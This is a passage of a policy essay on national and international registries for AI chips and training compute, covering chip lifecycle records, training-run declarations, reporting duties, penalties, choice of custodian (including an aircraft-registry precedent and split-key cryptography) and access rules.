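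The chip record doesn't need separate fields for speed and memory, because anyone can look these up from the model name. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes recording each chip's serial number, ownership history, transfers and declared end use. The ownership history helps investigators trace smuggled chips. The declared end use is much less useful, because a bank can rent a chip in the morning and an AI developer can rent the same chip in the afternoon, and the compute-use record covers this better.

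*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a basic compute-use registry in which data-centre operators record whether each job is training or inference, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. Someone could still split one large job so that it looks like several. Adding up chip-hours by customer catches the simplest form of splitting, and recording each customer's ultimate parent catches splitting across subsidiaries. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also proposes that cluster owners report foreseen uses and risks, though an owner renting out chips can only guess at these.

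A model's parameter count and the amount of its training data give regulators a second estimate of training compute, which they can compare with the figure the developer declares. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of that estimate, a regulator would have reason to ask about the difference.

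McKernon and colleagues would accept compute figures within 10% of an independent assessment. This margin is reasonable for most purposes but awkward near a threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a developer could report a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.5 × 10^24 and stay within the margin. The simplest remedy is to require developers to declare runs starting at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires the fullest declaration of any proposal, covering all the training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would need the code to see which training methods a developer is using, because the treaty would permit only approved ones. A registry that only limits the size of runs would not need the code.

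### One chip from factory to scrap

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a state-of-the-art chip, and that the registry track each chip from fabrication to destruction. The chip maker would then register a chip's identifier and model as soon as the foundry finishes it, listing itself as the owner. If registration began only at the first sale, the registry would have no record of a chip that disappeared from the maker's warehouse.

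In May the maker sells the chip to a cloud company in Rotterdam and reports the sale. The custodian changes the registered owner only once the cloud company confirms that the chip has arrived, and until then the maker remains responsible for it. Otherwise a dishonest seller could escape responsibility for a chip by naming a buyer that never received it.

A year later the cloud company moves the chip to a site in Norway, which changes its location but not its owner. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer, and would allow inspectors to watch. That makes sense between rivals who each suspect the other of hiding chips. A national registry could probably require only a notice, since operators often move hardware for ordinary reasons.

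An AI developer then rents the chip for three months. The rental belongs in the compute-use record, and the chip record can stay as it is. If the custodian had to change the chip record for every rental, a chip rented by the hour might need thousands of updates a year.

In 2030 the cloud company sells the chip to a university through a used-hardware dealer. The dealer and the university each confirm receipt, as the cloud company did. A registry is most likely to lose track of a chip during these later sales, because used-hardware dealers are smaller and less well known than the companies that buy from Nvidia.

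When the chip stops working in 2032, the university reports the failure but remains responsible for the chip, because under Scher and colleagues' draft a broken chip counts as a working one until somebody certifies its destruction. Without this rule, an owner could easily remove a working chip from the registry by reporting it broken. If an owner reported 5% of a 20,000-chip cluster as failed each year, and half of those reports were false, it would gain 500 unregistered chips annually. Finally, an approved firm destroys the chip under supervision and files a certificate. The custodian keeps the closed entry so it will notice if the same identifier turns up again.

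### One training run from notice to final figure

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 20,000 rented H100s for 20 days. The run would take 9.6 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A month before the start, the developer files a notice giving the site, the dates and these estimates. The cloud provider separately reports that it has reserved 20,000 chips for this customer.

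Hardware faults keep interrupting the run, which finishes after 24 days, having occupied the chips for 11.5 million chip-hours. The developer amends its declaration and explains the extra 1.9 million chip-hours with a log of the interruptions. It then fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP and declares a final total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP before release.

McKernon and colleagues would drop the first notice and require registration only before public deployment, because early figures are unreliable and developers abandon many models before release. They acknowledge that a model can do harm before deployment, for example if somebody steals it, and that US regulators already require drug companies to register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacture. A short first notice of size, place and date would meet much of their concern, since developers need those figures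 to book the chips anyway and can file the detailed entry when the model is finished.

When a developer releases a new version of a registered model, McKernon and colleagues would require another full entry only if the version exceeds the most capable earlier one by 20% in size, compute or data, or improves by a similar margin on a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise, developers would just report the new version's name and check their entries twice a year. The rule saves a lot of paperwork, but its wording should require developers to compare each version with the last one that had a full entry. If they could compare it with the one just before it, four successive increases of 19% would double the compute without triggering a full entry.

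### Who should report

The chip maker is the easiest party to regulate. Convergence Analysis, a research group, estimated in 2024 that a US rule requiring registration at manufacture would need only two or three companies to comply, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Other designers mostly rented out their chips through the cloud instead of selling them, which is another reason to require registration at manufacture. But a maker can't track its chips once the first buyer resells them. Convergence Analysis found that the US government would have to expand its legal reach drastically to make two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and that its allies would probably object.

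Owners can report resales and changes of location, so CFG puts the main duty on them. The data-centre operator knows what is in the building and how much power it draws, though the chips may belong to a tenant. A cloud provider knows who rented how many chip-hours. Only the developer knows for certain what the computing was for and how many FLOP went into the model, but it also has the most to gain from reporting a low figure.

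Since no single party knows everything, it is worth having two report the same event, as Asterisk suggested for training runs. Suppose each report is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. A custodian with one report per event has a wrong entry in 10% of cases and cannot tell which. With two, exactly one report is wrong in 18% of cases, and the custodian can find these because the reports don't match. Both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and the custodian misses the error only if the two reports agree.

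This depends on the reports being independent. If a cloud provider copies the developer's figure, the second report adds nothing. It helps if the two parties have different interests. A seller wants the registry to show that a chip has left its hands, while a buyer does not want to be held responsible for a chip it never received.

Google's reports would be hard to cross-check because the company designs AI chips, runs the data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models. Reports from different parts of Google would be little better as evidence than a single report. A verifier would have to get a second account from outside, for example from the foundry that made the chips or the company that supplies the electricity.

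### Chips already sold

A registry that started with new chips would leave out the millions already in use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to perhaps a million.

Scher and colleagues would first require each country to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and to update it every 90 days after that. The authorities would start with the largest sites and aim to be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would spend up to two years finding the rest. This order makes sense because most chips are in a small number of large clusters, although governments would need to do much of the work beforehand to meet the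 first-day target.

Investigators would check these declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, and distributors. If the records show that 10,000 chips entered a country, but owners declare only 8,800 and recyclers can document the destruction of 200, then 1,000 are unaccounted for. Some of those will have been thrown away without a receipt.

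The regulator should collect owners' declarations before comparing them with the sales records. Sending owners a list of their known purchases to confirm would save them some effort, but an owner with undeclared chips would then learn exactly which ones the regulator had missed.

Many owners would be admitting to an illegal purchase if they declared their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An amnesty could persuade some of these owners to come forward. It should have a firm closing date, or they will wait for another amnesty. An amnesty that excused late registration but not smuggling would be fairer to companies that obeyed the law, though it would attract fewer smugglers. An American amnesty would also do little for a buyer in China, who might fear that declaring the chips would lead investigators to the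 supplier.

Scher and colleagues prefer to offer chip owners financial incentives. Governments could buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site, or buy broken chips at a reduced price to destroy them. Incentives suit small owners best, since an owner of 20 ageing chips may value the cash more than the chips.

### Fines, bans and access to chips

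McKernon and colleagues recommend fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover, because a fixed sum large enough to matter to Google would ruin a small laboratory. The European Union's data protection law allows fines of up to 4%. Such fines suit established companies but not a shell company set up to hold smuggled chips, which has no turnover. For chip records, a regulator would also need a minimum fine per chip and the power to seize the hardware.

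Bans on dealing with anyone unregistered make other companies do some of the enforcement. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered large model or use its services. Customers would then ask the developer for proof of registration, and a developer that deceived the registry could lose its registration and with it the right to sell. McKernon and colleagues make this their main means of enforcement. They add a public database where customers can look up a model, with fines for those who use unregistered ones. They expect the ban to work best between businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money.

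Such a ban does not cover models that a company uses only in-house. But most developers need someone else's chips, so a similar rule for compute could forbid cloud providers to allocate more than a certain number of chip-hours to one training job without a declaration number. The equivalent for chips is a ban on buying, hosting or repairing unregistered ones.

Access to new chips can serve as a reward for reporting. BIS already does this on a small scale when it waives the licence for American companies' data centres in five countries in exchange for monthly reports. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that regulators could also reduce the supply of computing power to companies that have broken the rules. This could matter more than a fine to a company that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but it has much less effect on someone who is content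 with old chips or can buy from Huawei.

### Ghost chips

One objection to registration is that honest companies will register their chips while dishonest ones buy unregistered "ghost chips" on a black market. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a Cambridge-led paper, itself raises this danger, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy.

Hadfield and colleagues expect most registrations to come from people who mean no harm, and they see this as useful because those who avoid registering stand out and deserve a closer look. This reasoning holds for a company that sells a well-known model, but it is less convincing for a hidden cluster, which the authorities have to find before they can notice that it is unregistered.

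A black market in AI chips already exists. Export controls created the demand for smuggled H100s without any general registry of chips. A registry restricts nothing by itself, so owners' reasons to hide chips depend on how governments use the entries. Convergence Analysis expects that a globally enforced registry would reduce smuggling right away, which is plausible because resellers can now often divert chips without anyone asking where they went. But it gives no measurements to support this, and a strict limit on training could make unregistered chips more valuable than they are now.

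Ghost chips could be made less useful if chips needed frequent new licences to keep working, as *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes. If inspectors found that some chips were missing, the regulator would stop renewing their licences and the chips would soon shut down. The paper roughly estimates that developers could build a first version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, within three months and a sturdier one within six. The scheme would do little about chips already sold. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline to install new firmware, and that the security of current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a determined state.

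Ghost chips may be most useful to a developer that already has many registered ones. With 700 registered H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 418 days at 40% utilisation. Adding 300 ghost chips cuts this to 293 days and takes the cluster past the 800 needed to finish such a run within a year, while the registry still shows 700. The developer might escape notice until it released the model. But if it released the model after ten months, a regulator could work out that 700 chips were too few to train it in that time and ask where the others came from.

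## Choosing who holds the registry

A regulator can catch a developer with ghost chips in this way only if it can read the registry and trusts that nobody has altered the entries. That is fairly easy to arrange within one country but much harder when two rival states both rely on the records.

There are five main options. A chip vendor can keep the records, as Nvidia does with its Fleet Intelligence data. A national agency can keep them, as BIS does with shipment reports. States can set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An independent company or non-profit can run the registry while a separate body supervises it. Finally, rival states can each hold a copy of the registry or part of the key needed to read it.

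| Custodian | Conflict of interest | Power to compel reports | Exposure to one state | Resistance to theft | Funding | If a party withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | High, since it profits from the sales it records | Contracts and future supply, for its own chips only | High, to its home state | One database to attack | Chip sales | The records go with the vendor |
| National agency | Low at home, high in a rival's eyes | Strong within its borders | Complete | One database, with state protection | Taxes | A new government can close it |
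| International agency | Depends on who controls its council | Only through member states | Low if a treaty gives it immunity | One database that every intelligence service wants | Members' contributions | New reports stop, but old ones remain |
| Supervised operator | Low if neither side owns it | None of its own | The host country's courts | One database to attack | Users' fees | The supervisor can replace the operator |
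| Copies or split keys | Rivals watch each other | None of its own | Low for split keys | With split keys, an outsider must steal several | Each party pays for its own | Depends on how many shares open a record |

### Vendors and national agencies

A vendor can set up a registry quickly because it already knows which chips it has made and who bought them. Nvidia can require reporting in its contracts and withhold new chips from customers that refuse. But it has no such leverage over Google or over Huawei's customers. If each vendor kept its own registry, a regulator would have to combine several of them to learn which chips one cloud company owns.

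Nvidia would also lose a customer each time it reported a customer for diverting chips. The penalties for breaking export controls give it a strong reason to report anyway, but somebody else needs to be able to check that it does.

Moving a vendor's database abroad would do little to make it neutral. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require American cloud providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Chinese vendors are no more neutral, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work.

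National agencies have by far the strongest powers to make companies report, since they can fine them, search their premises and prosecute them. The other custodians mostly depend on these powers, because companies will rarely report to an international body unless their governments make them. So choosing an international custodian often means, in practice, choosing who gets a copy of a national register.

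Government databases are not safe from theft either. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. A thief who copied a chip registry could get the address of every large AI cluster in the country. Those addresses would interest burglars, since a single H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, and military planners even more. According to Scher and colleagues, one advantage of gathering chips at declared sites is that other states could disable them more easily if the owner's government broke the treaty, a risk that any state declaring its sites has to accept.

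### International agencies

States keep their own accounts of nuclear material and report to the IAEA, which checks those accounts. This makes the IAEA less centralised than people often assume. Most proposals for an international chip registry have a similar structure, but they differ on who would control the central body.

CFG wants the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to every country and governed jointly by its members. Owners of large clusters in member states would report to its Global Compute Registry and would have to disclose when part of a cluster moved to a non-member state. CFG accepts that the scheme needs China and suggests working through the G20, which includes China. Even so, China would be joining a body founded by the United States and six of its allies.

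*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes one central database that follows each chip from owner to owner, kept by a new technical body modelled on the IAEA or Intelsat. Under the proposal, this body might have no formal authority over states. It would set standards and flag problems, while national regulators and suppliers would handle enforcement, for example by cutting off a violator's access to ASML's lithography machines. Intelsat seems a poor model for this because it began as an intergovernmental satellite operator, and its members joined because they wanted the service it provided.

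Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, offers a better way to deal with reluctant states in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor whether states meet them. The United States and its allies would set up the chip registry under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, and would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

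Under this scheme, a country that refuses to report would lose its supply of new chips, and stockpiling would not help for long because chips become outdated quickly. But the threat works only while the allies make the best chips. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely leave China out, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. His registry would therefore help against smuggling, but Washington would not learn from it what Chinese developers were doing with chips made in China. He acknowledges that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement, much as some countries resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

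Any agency made up of states also has to deal with the status of Taiwan, where TSMC is based and which Beijing regards as part of China. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

A new international agency would take time to become useful. Belfield notes that the IAEA was founded in 1957, but that states did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Governments that want chip registries this decade will probably have to start with national ones.

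### An independent operator: the aircraft registry

A private company has run the Cape Town Convention's worldwide registry under international supervision for twenty years. The convention is a 2001 treaty on loans and leases secured on aircraft and other mobile equipment.

A bank that lends an airline money for an aircraft wants to be able to repossess it if the airline stops paying. The loan is risky because the aircraft can fly to a country with different laws. The convention lets the bank register an "international interest", which the treaty text published by Bahrain's Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission defines as an interest held by a creditor. Later lenders can search the registry and see the claim, and the lender that registered first generally has priority. According to 50 Sky Shades' *Aviareto one million registrations and half a trillion dollars of aircraft assets*, one of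 the registry's owners credits it with making finance cheaper and easier to get. The owner benefits from saying so, but the mechanism is plausible.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, supervises the registry. It held a worldwide tender, and the winner, Aviareto, has run the registry since 2006. Aviareto is a joint venture between the Irish government and SITA, an aviation technology company. Under the convention's aircraft protocol, ICAO appoints or reappoints the operator every five years. ICAO also owns the databases and archives, so a new operator could take over without collecting the data again. A chip registry's supervisor should likewise own its records, because an operator that owned them would be very hard to dismiss.

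**Liability.** Aviareto must compensate anyone who suffers a loss as a direct result of its mistakes or, with narrow exceptions, a fault in its system, and must carry insurance for this. It is not liable when a registrant gives it false information. Claims against it go to the High Court of Ireland.

Similar rules would suit a chip registry, but the sums could be large. Suppose an operator's mistake makes a developer appear to have hidden some of its chips, and a regulator halts the developer's training run on 20,000 rented H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each lost day would cost $960,000. An operator would want either a cap on its liability or a rule that regulators must confirm an entry before acting on it.

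The convention protects the registry's databases and archives from seizure and other legal process, though ICAO can waive the protection. People suing Aviareto can still get the documents they need for their case. One delegation questioned whether the supervisor and the operator needed immunity, according to the Registration Working Group's *WP17 Report by RWG*, a document from the drafting stage. A chip registry would need immunity, because otherwise a court or police force in the host country could obtain a foreign government's declarations.

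Immunity does not settle every conflict with the host's laws. After the EU imposed sanctions on Russia, lawyers disagreed over whether Aviareto, as an Irish company, was liable for not applying them. Corporate Jet Investor's *Sanctions* quotes a 2015 article by David Fennelly, an Irish barrister, who concluded that Aviareto was not liable, mainly because the EU had joined the convention. Fennelly thanked Aviareto's managing director, among others, for comments on the article.

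A treaty on chips should settle this question in advance, because many of the companies that matter most to the registry are already under sanctions. If the host joined American sanctions against a Chinese company, the host's government might forbid the custodian to deal with that company, and the company's chips would disappear from the registry.

Users fund the aircraft registry through fees. The regulations that ICAO (2020) issued for it contain a fee schedule, and the protocol requires the fees to cover the reasonable costs of running and supervising the system. No government can therefore weaken the registry simply by withholding an annual contribution. Fees could probably fund a chip registry too. If makers sold five million chips a year and paid $5 to register each one, the custodian would receive $25 million a year, and the fee would add less than 0.02% to the price of an H100.

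Some advocates of chip tracking would have an international non-profit hold the register and would add a refundable deposit. The maker might pay 5% of a new chip's price, and the non-profit would return the money in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip, as long as its entry was correct. This would give owners a reason to keep their entries up to date. For 20,000 H100s, the deposit would be about $31 million and would earn roughly $3.8 million over the five years at 4% interest. However, buyers would need more capital, which would be harder for a start-up than for Microsoft.

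The comparison with aircraft fails because the owners' motives differ. A bank registers its claim on an aircraft because it could otherwise lose its priority. A company with smuggled chips has a strong reason to stay out of a registry, and one with legal chips may see registration as only paperwork. Aviareto also has far less to keep secret, because anyone can search its registry, and it does not need to send inspectors to look for hidden aircraft.

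Lenders might give companies some of the motive to register that they otherwise lack. In 2023 CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips, and a bank making such a loan would want to know that nobody else has a claim on the same hardware. If lenders insisted on registration, many large cloud companies would register without being forced to, but smugglers and companies that pay cash would not.

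Chips and aircraft also need different rules on when an entry ends. *The road to Cape Town was paved with good intentions*, published in Corporate Jet Investor, says that registrations in the aircraft registry never lapse and that this causes "a whole host of problems". Permanent entries would be an advantage for chips, because if entries lapsed after five years, the owner of a working chip could leave the registry just by waiting.

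### Copies and split keys

Rivals can also keep a registry without a common custodian. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic arms were located. Each government then had its own copy, which the other could not alter or delete. The same method would work for chips if both governments were willing to show each other everything. If they are not, they can exchange encrypted copies and split the key.

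Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a way of doing this in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Hide it in a curve such as

y = 7 + 2x + 3x²

whose value at x = 0 is the secret. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the curve has the values 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92, and these are the five shares. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out the equation and find the 7. Two holders cannot, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

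Now suppose that the United States holds two of the five shares, China holds two and a neutral party holds one.

| Who agrees to open a record | Shares | If three are needed | If four are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 2 | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| China alone | 2 | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| Neutral party alone | 1 | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| United States and neutral party | 3 | Opens | Stays closed |
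| China and neutral party | 3 | Opens | Stays closed |
| United States and China | 4 | Opens | Opens |

Opening a record takes three shares, so any two of the three parties can open one together, and none can do it alone. The neutral party's one share therefore counts for as much as a rival's two, and its vote decides whenever the rivals disagree. If China asked to see an American developer's declaration and the United States objected, the neutral party would decide, and Washington would have a strong reason to put pressure on it, as Beijing would if the request went the other way.

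The neutral party would also be an obvious target for hackers. An outsider has to steal three shares to read a record, but the United States and China each already hold two and need only one more.

Raising the requirement to four shares relieves the pressure on the neutral party because its decision no longer matters. Both rivals would then have to agree every time, and a government with something to hide would refuse.

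A better solution is to have more neutral parties. If three of them hold one share each, and any four of the seven shares open a record, a rival has to win over two neutral parties instead of one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others. The chance that a rival's pressure succeeds then falls from 10% to 2.8%. But the neutral parties would have to be independent of each other. If all three were in countries that relied on American chips, one threat from the US government might sway them all.

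The number of shares needed to open the records also matters if a state leaves. Suppose China withdraws and destroys its two shares. If three of the five shares are needed, the United States and the neutral party could still open everything China had declared, and China might refuse to join on those terms. If four are needed, nobody could open anything, so either rival could make the archive unreadable by withdrawing and destroying its shares. One compromise would be to need only three shares but require the neutral party to destroy its share of a departing state's records after, say, two years. Investigators would have time to finish their work, and the departing state would know that its old declarations would not stay open to its rival forever.

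Each record needs its own key, because whoever puts a key together can read everything it protects. Five 32-byte shares for each of 20 million records take up about 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Splitting keys cannot take back information a government has already read, or show that an entry was true.

Belfield describes a stronger use of the same idea, in which the chips for a frontier training run would not start until every party had cryptographically approved the run. He compares this to distributing a veto. A state that agreed to this would let foreign governments stop its own developers, a much larger concession than letting a rival read a record.

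### A custodian for the United States and China

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, but a government that objects to the possibility of tracking is very unlikely to let Nvidia keep a list of where China's chips are. Washington would presumably object to a registry held by Huawei.

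Scher and colleagues' draft treaty puts both rivals in charge instead of a neutral party. Countries would send their registers to a Coalition Technical Body, which would answer to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council would appoint the body's director for a four-year term and could recall the director early. Each member could veto the body's decisions. The body would also have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered.

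Under this arrangement, neither government would have to trust the custodian to pass on bad news, because each would see every declaration and could compare it with its own intelligence. The drawback is that Beijing would see whatever American companies had declared, and Washington would see whatever Chinese companies had declared. Restricting the fields in the registry and using split keys would reduce this exposure.

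Deadlock is a bigger problem, because the draft requires consensus on the Council before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site. On a two-member Council, each government could block an inspection of its own territory. The other government would learn something from a refusal and might treat it as a reason to leave the treaty, but it would still not know what was in the building. The Council's members would also pay for the technical body, so either could seriously damage it by not paying. Adding a few other states to the Council would not solve the deadlock if they all had vetoes too.

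American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government needed to see the other's records to agree to this, but a limit on training runs would require such access. Negotiators would have to decide early who would hold the registry, because neither government could judge whether the limit was worth having without knowing what it would be allowed to see.

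A neutral host would be hard to find. CFG does not name one for its consortium, and the other proposals mainly cover how their bodies would be governed. Most countries with the technical skills need something from one of the rivals. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, can import advanced American chips only under BIS's licensing rules, so the US government could easily put pressure on a host there. Even Switzerland, which hosted the 2024 talks, would have faced limits on its chip imports under a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

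The most workable arrangement is probably for each of the two governments to compel reports from its own companies and keep its own register, while an operator in a third country holds encrypted copies. A treaty would give the operator immunity, funding independent of its owners and a fixed term, as Aviareto has. Several neutral parties in different countries would each hold a share of the decryption key. Nobody has tried this with chips, and it would take longer to negotiate than an exchange of lists, but neither government would have to trust the other or any single third country.

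### The objection that a registry concentrates power

A custodian that knows who owns every large cluster can tell who could train a frontier model. If it can also refuse licences or switch off chips, it can decide who may train one. Several proposals go at least some way towards combining these powers. CFG sees its registry as groundwork for a possible later organisation that would manage access to compute. Scher and colleagues' draft allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify that their owners were complying.

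Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, such as centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. Their main reply is that having no treaty would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. They think a treaty that prevented this would reduce the concentration of power overall.

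This argument is more convincing if one thinks that superintelligence is coming soon and that the treaty would stop it. It gives little support to more modest schemes. A national registry set up to catch smugglers would not prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so its supporters have to show that it is acceptable without that benefit. The draft treaty would also give a great deal of power to just two governments, one of them a one-party state.

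Scher and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard: control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They say little about how these would work, but some details can be filled in from the other proposals.

Narrow powers are the easiest to write into law. Belfield estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about 0.00026% of all chips, so a registry can leave out almost everything that ordinary people own. The law can also list the purposes for which officials may use the entries and require new legislation to add another. Without that limit, a company that registered its chips for national statistics might find a few years later that officials were using the same entry to decide whether it could buy more.

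Separating record-keeping from enforcement also helps. The technical body in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* could flag a suspicious entry, but only a national regulator could impose a penalty, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The paper treats the body's weaker position mainly as a limitation, but it also prevents a corrupt or captured custodian from shutting down a company by itself.

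Staff could still misuse what they see, for example by selling one company's expansion plans to a competitor. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA binds its staff to confidentiality and that leakers face criminal penalties. A chip registry should have the same rules. It should also keep a log of all searches, which staff cannot edit and someone outside the custodian reviews.

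## Deciding who may see what

People outside the custodian's staff will also want to read a registry. A dealer in used chips wants to know whether a seller owns them, and a foreign government wants to know whether a training run stayed under a limit. Neither needs the whole database, so it is easier to settle access by deciding which questions each reader may ask.

### Four levels of access

The lowest level of access is a status check, which returns only yes or no. A buyer gives a chip's identifier and the seller's name, and learns whether the seller is the registered owner. The next level is totals, such as a country's stock of chips in H100-equivalents or the chip-hours its data centres spent on training in one quarter. Above that are single records, each covering one chip, one customer's use or one training run. The highest level is the evidence behind a record, such as invoices, job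 logs or training code.

A single status check reveals very little, but someone who can run enough of them can rebuild the registry. Suppose a rival guesses the serial numbers of 20 million chips and asks five questions about each: whether it belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. A program that sent 100 questions a second would get through all 100 million in under twelve days. The custodian can prevent this by limiting the number of questions and requiring a code that only the chip's owner can give to a buyer. A country's total can also reveal one company's figures if that company owns most of the chips there.

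### Who gets which level

In the matrix below, the home regulator is the regulator in the country where the chips are located or, for a training-run declaration, where the developer has its headquarters.

| Reader | Status check | Totals | Single records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarant | Own entries | Published totals | Own entries | Own files |
| Custodian staff | Yes | Yes | For assigned work | After a discrepancy, two people together |
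| Home regulator | Yes | Yes | Routinely | After a discrepancy |
| Other states | For a chip or site they name | Quarterly, by country | After a formal challenge | After a finding of violation, enough to judge it |
| Auditors | Yes | Yes | For their assigned cases | For their assigned cases, on site |
| Cloud providers and chip buyers | With a code from the customer or seller | Published totals | No | No |
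| Courts | Yes | Yes | By order, through the home regulator | By order, in closed session |
| Researchers | No | Detailed totals, under contract | Without names, under contract | No |
| Public | No | Yearly | A summary after a finding of violation | No |

The hardest question to settle is whether other states may see individual records. A government that could read every declaration would learn when a foreign developer planned its next model and how large the training run would be. If it could read none, it would have to trust the custodian's assurance that a suspicious run was legal. One compromise is to open individual records only after a formal challenge, but two rivals that limit each other's training may want more access than that.

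The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and compute providers check the notification before granting access to the chips. The provider only needs confirmation that a valid notification exists and covers the customer's order. If Google could read Anthropic's notification, it would learn the plans of a company that is both its customer and its competitor.

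The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear tests, offers a precedent for giving researchers access to data. Researchers describe their project and, if it passes review, sign a confidentiality contract and get only the data they need. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022) covers outside scientists who work for the organisation, and excludes analyses of specific verification cases. A compute registry could likewise let researchers study how often chips fail, but not study ongoing investigations. The custodian would have to remove names from the data and also leave out the largest users, such as OpenAI, whose records would be recognisable by their size.

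For the public, CFG proposes a yearly report on how much computing power exists worldwide and how fast it is likely to grow.

Courts are a risk because a company might sue a competitor mainly to obtain its declarations. An international custodian should be immune from court orders to disclose them, so a court would have to go through the home regulator. A judge could then read the record privately and release only what is needed to decide the case.

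Even the custodian's staff should rarely hold evidence. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows inspectors to review code and data at the training site but forbids them to take data or storage devices away. The custodian's database would then contain no training code for a thief to steal.

### What opens a higher level

Some access should follow a routine schedule rather than depend on someone making an accusation. Home regulators could receive updated records every 90 days, and other states could receive totals every quarter.

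When two reports on a training run disagree, the custodian and the home regulator should see more of the record, but other governments should not at first. If each report is wrong 10% of the time, a registry with 1,000 training runs a year would have about 180 mismatches, most of them honest mistakes. If every mismatch opened the record to all governments, they would see nearly a fifth of all declarations. A cloud provider could also misreport a customer's usage on purpose to expose the customer's plans. The home regulator might have 14 days to resolve a mismatch, after which the custodian would tell other states the size of the mismatch but not show them the record.

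A state that wants to see a single record would have to make a formal challenge and give its reasons. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a request for an inspection must be based on data from the shared sensors or on intelligence that a state has gathered lawfully. Scher and colleagues would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. A limit like this discourages speculative requests, because a state that wastes requests on competitors' sites has fewer left for real suspicions.

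Evidence should go to every member state only after a finding of violation, and then only the part they need to judge that finding. For the other triggers, access should end when the case closes. Otherwise a state that once made a challenge could keep reading a developer's records for years.

### Closed files or shared data

Under an earlier version of the draft treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It, governments would send declarations and training code to an international agency. The agency would share nothing about declared runs unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every party enough information to determine whether one had occurred.

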